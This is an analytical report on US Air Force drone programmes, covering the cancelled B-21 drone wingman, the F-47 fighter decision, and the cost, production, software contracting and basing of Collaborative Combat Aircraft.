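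Kendall still called the expensive drones "attritable", by which he meant only that no one was on board. The laboratory had used the word for a price range. A commander could in principle sacrifice a $320 million drone, but few could afford to do so often.

### Why the bomber drone failed

In February 2022 the Air Force surveyed companies on what they could offer. The unclassified survey described a subsonic drone with a range of at least 1,500 nautical miles that could carry at least 4,000 pounds and operate among dense enemy sensors. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, a former bomber pilot, expected the real requirement to be nearer 3,000 nautical miles and 10,000 pounds.

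There was already reason to doubt that such an aircraft would be cheap. The Navy's MQ-25, a carrier-based drone tanker, cost about $121 million per aircraft, 28 per cent more than an F-35C, though it was neither armed nor stealthy.

Kendall openly doubted the bomber drone from the start. In March he said he was "quite convinced" that mixing piloted and uncrewed aircraft was cost-effective for NGAD but only "hopeful" about the bomber. In July he told Breaking Defense that a drone with a range similar to the bomber's was "not turning out to be cost effective" (*Air Force scraps B-21 drone wingman concept*). Removing the crew can make a small aircraft much cheaper, he said, but in a large one the crew accounts for only a small part of the weight and cost.

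As a hypothetical example, suppose that the cockpit, ejection seats, life support and the structure that carries them add $30 million to the price of any combat aircraft. A small jet that costs $100 million with a crew would cost $70 million without one, a saving of 30 per cent. A large bomber that costs $600 million with a crew would cost $570 million without one, a saving of 5 per cent. To halve the original price, designers would have to cut another $20 million from the small jet and another $270 million from the bomber.

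They could save the $20 million by giving the small drone fewer sensors, a simpler engine or a shorter working life, and having other aircraft in the formation do the jobs it couldn't. The bomber's drone was harder to cut back because it had to carry enough fuel to match the B-21's range and be stealthy enough not to reveal the bomber.

A smaller drone would not have solved the problem. An aircraft's range depends largely on the share of its take-off weight that is fuel, so a drone half the size of the B-21 could in principle fly as far, but it would carry roughly half the load. Two of them would then cost as much as one B-21 and carry about the same load. That could still be worthwhile for spreading the risk or sparing crews, but it would not save money as Kendall wanted.

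This reasoning is persuasive, but the public cannot check the numbers because the Air Force has not published its cost study or the B-21's payload. Kendall's decision also applied only to a drone with a range similar to the B-21's, and a different kind of drone might have been approved.

### Cheaper help for the B-21

Others soon proposed relaxing the range condition. In August 2022 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that experts at a three-day workshop still saw value in cheap, less sophisticated drones for the bomber. Clark develops this idea in *The B-21 Cannot Go It Alone*. He agrees that a drone flying the whole way from Missouri or Hawaii to the South China Sea would need the B-21's range, speed and stealth, and might then be too expensive to buy in large numbers. He proposes launching small drones near the target instead. They would join the bomber for the last part of its flight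 to jam radars, act as decoys or attack air defences.

Clark suggests having aircraft, ships or ground troops launch the drones. He prefers uncrewed launchers, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter vessel, its Orca submarine or the MQ-9B drone, because a destroyer or transport plane might not survive that close to China.

This would avoid the cost of giving the drones long range but make the mission harder to organise. The launcher has to reach the right place and survive there, and the drones have to meet a bomber that is trying to avoid detection. Clark acknowledges that the networks and the planning and control software did not yet exist. His plan also suits decoys and jammers much better than it suits drones that carry extra weapons for the bomber, which was part of Kendall's original aim.

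The Air Force left open the possibility of some kind of partner for the B-21. When Kendall ended the long-range drone, he said other ideas for the B-21 family were "interesting" but secret. Four months later, Jobe described the CCA as an extension of the F-22, the F-35, the E-7 and "perhaps" a bomber. The service has apparently not announced a drone for the B-21 since then. *USAF Confirms Bombers Could Have A Major Air-To-Air Combat Role* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it is exploring air-to-air weapons for the bombers themselves, alongside a larger fighter fleet and the CCAs.

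The Air Force is preparing to build the B-21 faster. In 2022 it planned to buy at least 100. In January 2025 Kendall said that China's nuclear build-up might justify a higher production rate than the modest one he had approved years earlier, and that he had asked industry what extra capacity would cost. On 23 February 2026 the Air Force announced an agreement with Northrop Grumman to expand capacity. In July it confirmed that each B-21 would have two pilots, according to *US Air Force confirms B-21 Raider will have two-pilot crew* (Singsit, 2026).

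### The pause in the NGAD fighter

After the bomber's drone was dropped, the question was how much the piloted fighter that would fly with drones should cost. The NGAD fighter grew out of a technology programme that Kendall started around 2014, in his earlier Pentagon post. He put $1 billion into the five-year budget, split between the Air Force, the Navy and DARPA. Companies had contracts by about 2015 and built experimental aircraft. An Air Force official disclosed one secret demonstrator in 2020. Rosenberg reports in *US Air Force Secretary Kendall describes potential Next-Generation Air Dominance concepts* that Kendall appeared to confirm in January 2025 that there had been several.

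The Air Force then wrote requirements for what Kendall called "essentially an F-22 replacement". It was close to choosing a builder in the summer of 2024 when he paused the programme.

He gave two main reasons. The first was money. The fighter needed more than $20 billion in further development, and each aircraft would then cost several times as much as an F-35. Congress had capped defence spending, and the Air Force also had to find about $40 billion for cost overruns on its new nuclear missile, the Sentinel. The second was that senior Air Force operators had begun to doubt the design. The requirements were several years old, the threat had changed, and CCAs had made other ways of doing the job possible.

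Kendall brought in a panel to check the Air Force's analysis. Maj Gen Luke Cropsey chaired it, and the members included three former Air Force chiefs of staff and Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon acquisition chief who had worked on early stealth aircraft. All the members had close ties to stealth programmes, so they were perhaps unlikely to conclude that the Air Force should stop building stealth fighters.

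The review lasted three or four months and compared several options:

- The Air Force could build the F-22 replacement as planned.
- It could design a cheaper, multi-role fighter, more like a successor to the F-35, whose main job would be managing CCAs.
- It could rely more on long-range strike.

Kendall also mentioned the possibility of continuing to buy F-35s, concentrating on CCAs and building no new piloted fighter, but he was "not quite ready" for that.

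By his account, most of the group saw value in going ahead with the fighter, partly to keep the companies that build fighters in business, but thought other needs should be funded first.

On 5 December 2024 the Air Force said it would leave the decision to the next administration. It extended development work to keep the options open, according to Rosenberg in *US Air Force defers Next-Generation Air Dominance decisions to next administration*. Kendall argued that his successors would have to live with the choice and carry it out. But the unpublished fiscal 2026 budget he prepared had no money for the fighter, he later revealed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Air Force Secretary Didn’t Include NGAD in His 2026 Budget Plan*. He had put anti-satellite weapons and air base defence ahead of it, and said that without base defence the F-22s, F-35s and F-47s "will never get off the ground".

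### The F-47

In March 2025, however, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the fighter as the F-47. The Air Force said Boeing offered the "best overall value". Kendall and his former acquisition chief, Andrew Hunter, said Lockheed Martin's rival design had been very close technically.

The new administration chose the F-47 over the cheaper concepts from the review. Kendall described it as a "pretty direct descendant of the F-22" that gained the ability to control CCAs while he was Secretary. He expected it to cost more than twice as much as an F-35, or over $180 million based on the magazine's figure of roughly $90 million for an F-35. Hunter said the first version would total roughly 100 aircraft and later versions would be open to new competition, but he was unsure how many F-47s the Air Force would ever build.

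By July 2026 the F-47 had entered engineering and manufacturing development, the phase in which Boeing builds and tests a small number of aircraft. Stassis (2026), in *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*, reports a first flight planned for 2028 and a fleet of at least 185. The programme received $3.45 billion for fiscal 2026, and the Air Force asked for more than $5 billion for 2027. Trevithick (2026), in *Full F-47 Production Line "Not Too Far Away"*, reports that in September an Air Force general said a full production line was "not too far away", while Boeing continued a multi-billion-dollar expansion in St. Louis.

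### Did CCAs weaken the case for an expensive fighter?

Kendall thought CCAs weakened the case for the NGAD fighter. If CCAs carry some of the radar, jammers and missiles, the piloted aircraft can be smaller and simpler. *USAF seeking cheaper NGAD amid re-conceptualisation* (Rosenberg, 2024) reports that in September 2024 Kendall called the F-35's price roughly the "upper bounds" of what he wanted to pay. He also asked people whether they would spend $200 million on one NGAD fighter or on one F-35 and four CCAs.

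Industry officials replied that the cheaper package would save less than it appeared to. They put a CCA at $27 million or more and expected each formation to need five or six. With an $80 million fighter, that comes to between $215 million and $242 million. They considered this close to the price of the NGAD fighter alone, which outside estimates put near $300 million. A smaller fighter would also carry less fuel and might need a new stealthy tanker, and more aircraft would need more maintenance staff.

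The reply has a weakness, because the NGAD fighter would lead CCAs too. If both fighters led the same number of drones, the formation with the $80 million fighter would still cost $220 million less than the one with the $300 million fighter. The cheaper fighter might need more drones to make up for what it lacked, but at $27 million each, eight more would cost $216 million, slightly less than the saving.

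The way the Air Force plans to control its drones is a better argument for the expensive fighter. If a person must approve each shot over a line-of-sight link, a piloted aircraft has to stay within radio range of the fighting. The farther the CCAs go into defended airspace, the more stealth and range the piloted aircraft needs. Players in the Mitchell Institute's wargames wanted CCAs in addition to advanced fighters.

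This is a strong argument for having some survivable piloted aircraft, but it does not show that an F-35 would be inadequate. That depends on how close the controller must come and how well an F-35 would survive there, both of which are classified. The October 2026 flight slightly strengthens the case for the cheaper option, since it showed that a fighter designed long before CCAs can direct one.

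CCAs probably strengthened the case for keeping a pilot near the fight but weakened the case for putting so many other functions in the pilot's aircraft. Like the Air Force, the Navy has chosen a new piloted fighter that will control drones. In September 2026 it gave Boeing a contract worth more than $20 billion for that fighter, the F/A-XX. But Rear Adm Michael Donnelly, who then ran the Navy's air warfare division, said in 2025 that it could be the service's last piloted fighter (Losey, 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy’s F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*).

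## From a planning figure of 1,000 to production

The Air Force had to plan bases and crews for the CCA long before anyone settled what the piloted fighter would cost. In early 2023 Kendall gave his planners a rough figure of 1,000 CCAs, which he explained at a conference in Colorado on 7 March.

### Where the 1,000 came from

As DefenseScoop's *Air Force planning for 1,000 robotic wingmen* reports, Kendall assumed two CCAs for each of 200 NGAD fighters and two more for each of 300 F-35s:

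(2 × 200) + (2 × 300) = 1,000

Kendall said the figure of 1,000 was an assumption for studying bases, organisation, training, test ranges and upkeep, and that it "isn't an inventory objective". He called it "just a reasonable starting point" and said a fighter might later direct more than two drones. With five drones per fighter, the most he had suggested in 2021, the same 500 fighters would need 2,500.

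People soon treated the number as a goal. Breaking Defense's *Next gen numbers* reported the same day that the Air Force planned a "nominal" first purchase of 1,000. In April 2024 the Air Force said it aimed to deliver "at least 1,000 CCAs", and Kendall told Congress that it might buy up to 2,000. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* said the service "intends to field approximately 1,000".

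The assumptions behind the calculation had changed. The F-22, which Kendall left out, became the first aircraft that CCAs must work with, and the Air Force now plans at least 185 F-47s, not 200 NGAD fighters. A fleet of 1,000 may still be about right, and Sharp's estimates of wartime losses pointed to at least that many. But the Air Force has apparently not published a newer calculation, so the public case for the goal still rests on one that Kendall meant for other purposes.

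### What a CCA should cost

Kendall set the price target as a share of an F-35's price. In March 2023 he wanted a "fraction", by July less than half, and by 2024 roughly a third, which he put at $25 million to $30 million. CSIS gives $80 million to $110 million for recent American F-35s, so a third would be $27 million to $37 million. A target set this way also rises whenever the F-35's price does.

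The Air Force Research Laboratory's earlier programme for low-cost attritable aircraft, which produced the XQ-58, had aimed for a much lower price of $3 million per drone. The House of Representatives tried to restore that target in a defence bill, but Kendall strongly opposed the attempt.

CSIS accepted that $25 million might be reasonable for an aircraft with good sensors and weapons, but feared that the Air Force would keep adding features. Uncrewed aircraft can still be expensive. The Global Hawk can cost $130 million or more, mostly because of its sensors and small production run. Gen David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, also warned against hanging extra requirements on the CCA "like Christmas tree ornaments".

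CSIS also complained that the Air Force was trying to save money through lower performance and shorter service lives, and had paid too little attention to wasteful manufacturing. It pointed to United Launch Alliance, a rocket company that cut its prices by nearly half without a launch failure after SpaceX began taking its customers.

So far the price seems to have held. In March 2026 Gen White said the programme was "well within" a cost limit set early on, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports that officials say costs are below the $30 million projection.

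That September, Meink said the Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA), a smaller drone for reconnaissance and strike, should cost about half as much as a CCA and a tenth as much as a fifth-generation fighter, the class that includes the F-35 (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*). By that comparison, a CCA would currently cost roughly a fifth as much as an F-35, or $16 million to $22 million at CSIS's prices. Meink used round fractions, so this estimate could easily be off by several million dollars. It may also leave out expensive sensors, which CSIS noted the Air Force could pay for from another part of its budget.

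The size of the fleet depends heavily on this price. At $30 million each, 1,000 CCAs would cost $30 billion. Kendall's original rule allowed a price of up to $150 million, half that of a $300 million NGAD fighter. At that price, $30 billion would buy only 200 CCAs. Each would also cost more than an F-35, so the Air Force could get a larger fleet by buying F-35s instead.

### From five companies to two

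The Air Force buys CCAs in rounds called increments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists the five companies that won the first design contracts in 2024: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

Kendall had some reason to think a CCA could be built quickly. In March 2023 he said he had asked the department's Scientific Advisory Board whether the technology was ready for a programme leading to production, and that the board had answered "yes", though outsiders have only his account of this.

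On 24 April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build and fly test aircraft close to the production design. The three losers could still bid for production, but they would have to pay for at least two years of development themselves. CSIS thought the possibility of rival bids would keep pressure on the winners. That pressure was probably weak, because a company without a flying prototype had little chance of winning a production contract in 2026.

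Both winners started from existing designs. In 2023 Anduril, a young company backed by venture capital, bought the firm that had developed the Fury drone. General Atomics based its aircraft on the experimental XQ-67A, which first flew in February 2024 and favoured endurance over speed. Its CCA, the YFQ-42A, flew in August 2025, 16 months after the contract. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October, after missing a September target (Tirpak, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*).

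On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies contracts for final development and production, four months ahead of schedule. The production aircraft are the FQ-42A, since named Vengeance, and the FQ-44A Fury. Tirpak had reported that officials might "pay a little more" for extra production capacity, which two factories would provide.

Several combat tests followed the contracts. The YFQ-44A fired a live missile in July, and the first flight under an F-22 pilot's control came in October. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that CCAs had flown together for the first time and practised tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported the General Atomics aircraft's missile launch in December.

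The Air Force chose this overlap. Its programme slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, include the line "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected", where concurrency means starting production before testing is finished. According to the slides, experiments with the prototypes continued despite a mishap. If a later test exposes a fault, the Air Force may have to repair aircraft it has already bought. That has happened with the F-35, whose technical problems made some early aircraft less useful. The risk is easier to accept with a $30 million drone, especially if new software can fix the fault.

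### Why the Air Force buys the software separately

The Air Force buys mission autonomy, the software that determines how a CCA carries out a pilot's orders, under separate contracts. In June 2026 it put six companies into a six-year pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month competitions, and plans to choose a main supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. It can buy licences from any of the six afterwards.

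If one contract covered both the aircraft and its software, the Air Force might have to accept poor software to get a good aircraft, or the reverse. Separate contracts also let software companies compete even if they couldn't afford to build a jet. The Air Force hopes that competition will keep these companies working on their software after they win. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the needs of pilots and other operators, judged partly on their feedback.

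The arrangement depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of technical standards that the government owns. Any mission software that follows the standards should run on any CCA. The standards also keep mission software separate from the code that flies the aircraft. Safety certification of flight software is slow, so manufacturers tend to freeze the code once it is certified. CSIS argues that the Air Force can now update the mission software without changing the certified flight code.

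By February 2026, software from Collins and Shield AI was flying on CCA prototypes. The Air Force said the work showed that "mission software can be decoupled from specific vehicle hardware", Defense One reports. Switching software suppliers could still be slow. In 2024, according to CSIS, Shield AI took 180 days to put its software on a Kratos drone. The common standards may shorten that, but a switch that takes months would be of little use in a short war over Taiwan.

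Separating hardware from software also has drawbacks. CSIS acknowledges that Apple, SpaceX and the Chinese drone maker DJI have done well by designing the two together. A company that makes both is responsible for making them work together, whereas two suppliers can blame each other for problems and leave the Air Force to resolve them. Anduril is also competing to supply software for aircraft that it and General Atomics build, so the Air Force will have to make sure that rival software suppliers get equal access to Anduril's FQ-44A.

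### From 100 aircraft to 500

The near-term goals have risen quickly, but they do not all count the same thing:

| Date of statement | Number of CCAs | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Over 100 | On order or delivered by September 2029 |
| June 2026 | Over 150 | Combat-capable aircraft procured by the end of the decade |
| September 2026 | At least 500 | In service by 2032 |

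Meink announced the last goal in a speech on 14 September 2026: "We intend to have at least 500 of these in service by 2032". *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) also reports the announcement. In March, White had said that planners were reconsidering the production numbers, including whether to build more Increment 1 aircraft to avoid a gap before Increment 2. The new goal probably came from that review. Meink also wants 500 MMAs by 2032. Some reports add the two goals to get about 1,000 new aircraft by that year, which is a different figure from the eventual fleet of 1,000 CCAs.

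To go from 150 CCAs at the end of 2030 to 500 at the end of 2032, the Air Force would need 175 a year. Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35s to all its customers in 2025, though a CCA is a much simpler aircraft. Buying 175 CCAs a year would cost about $5.3 billion at $30 million each, or $3.5 billion at $20 million each.

The budget is growing but is still far below that. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force identified $804 million for CCAs, $678 million of it from a one-off spending act. For 2027 it requested $996.5 million to begin buying Increment 1 aircraft, enough for at most 33 at $30 million each. It also requested $1.4 billion for research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). The two requests total about $2.4 billion. Two years earlier, the Air Force had planned only $1.65 billion for 2027, according to the January 2025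 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). But purchases would have to grow several times over by about 2030.

CCAs will also compete with piloted fighters for this money. The Air Force wants 1,558 piloted fighters by 2035, up from 1,098 in 2026, and says CCAs will not replace any of them. The defence bills before Congress in 2026 also would not count CCAs toward the legal minimum number of fighters. Yet Meink expects CCAs to perform "many of the missions that manned fighters currently execute". If he is right, the Air Force's need for piloted fighters seems unlikely to stay the same. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask what the Air Force assumed about CCAs when it set the fighter goal.

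### The argument over Increment 2

The Air Force first planned Increment 2 as a stealthier, more capable and more expensive aircraft. It reconsidered after wargames suggested that large numbers of simple CCAs would be more valuable in the Pacific. In September 2025 Meink said he wanted the price to be "maybe half" that of Increment 1, or about $15 million.

Industry officials told Tirpak that this would buy something closer to a reusable cruise missile than a wingman that could survive in combat. One argued that without some stealth, CCAs would be "expensive cannon fodder". Lockheed Martin stands to gain from this argument because it is developing Vectis, a stealthy CCA derived from a design the Air Force had found too expensive for Increment 1.

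A stealthier aircraft that costs twice as much is worth the price if it more than halves the loss rate, assuming that both aircraft do equally useful work on each sortie. If enemy defences destroy 8 per cent of CCAs on each sortie, a $15 million aircraft costs an average of $1.2 million per sortie in losses. A $30 million aircraft costs the same if its loss rate is 4 per cent. To make this comparison, the Air Force would need good estimates of how each design fares against Chinese defences, and any such estimates are classified.

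A $15 million CCA would cost a twentieth as much as a $300 million fighter, a large departure from Kendall's first price rule. It would better fit his reason for wanting drones, because commanders could accept losing many more of them. The bigger change would be in how CCAs fight. Kendall compared them to the sensor pods and weapons under a fighter's wings, but carried by a separate aircraft under the pilot's control. A CCA that resembled a reusable cruise missile would be more like the expendable drones that players in the Mitchell Institute's wargames sent ahead of the fighters.

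The MMA may also weaken the case for a cheap Increment 2. It already covers reconnaissance and strike at half the price of a CCA, so a second cheap drone would be most useful if it could fight other aircraft. The Air Force gave nine companies preliminary contracts for Increment 2 in late 2025 but had not set production plans by March 2026. Foreign partners may take part, and in April 2026 the Air Force announced an agreement for the Netherlands to acquire prototype CCAs.

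### Schedule, bases and upkeep

In 2024 CSIS criticised the programme for arriving too late. The Air Force would not have many CCAs until the end of the decade, while American intelligence reported that Xi Jinping had told China's military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee expressed the same concern. The Air Force has since raised its goals and signed the production contracts early, but it will still have few CCAs in service in 2027.

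The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that major weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also found that 18 of 40 programmes on a faster route, meant to take five years, started with immature technology. GAO did not assess the CCA individually, but the programme has moved much faster than average. Anduril and General Atomics received production contracts 26 months after they were chosen. GAO's warning about immature technology probably applies more to the CCA's mission autonomy than to its airframes, which came from existing designs.

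The Congressional Research Service asked whether the Air Force had planned properly for storing, moving and maintaining hundreds of large drones, and suggested that Congress could request a report. The Air Force says most CCAs will seldom fly in peacetime. Crews will train mainly in simulators, and the aircraft can stay in crates, some of them at forward bases. Beale Air Force Base in California will host a unit that keeps CCAs ready to deploy.

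This should reduce fuel and maintenance bills, but it is less suited to wartime. Ground crews would have to unpack, fuel and arm the aircraft while Chinese missiles were hitting their bases. Simulator training also gives crews less practice with the faults that real aircraft develop. An experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is working on these problems with the prototypes. It finished an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California in April 2026, and in August the Air Force reported tests of a portable ground-control system.
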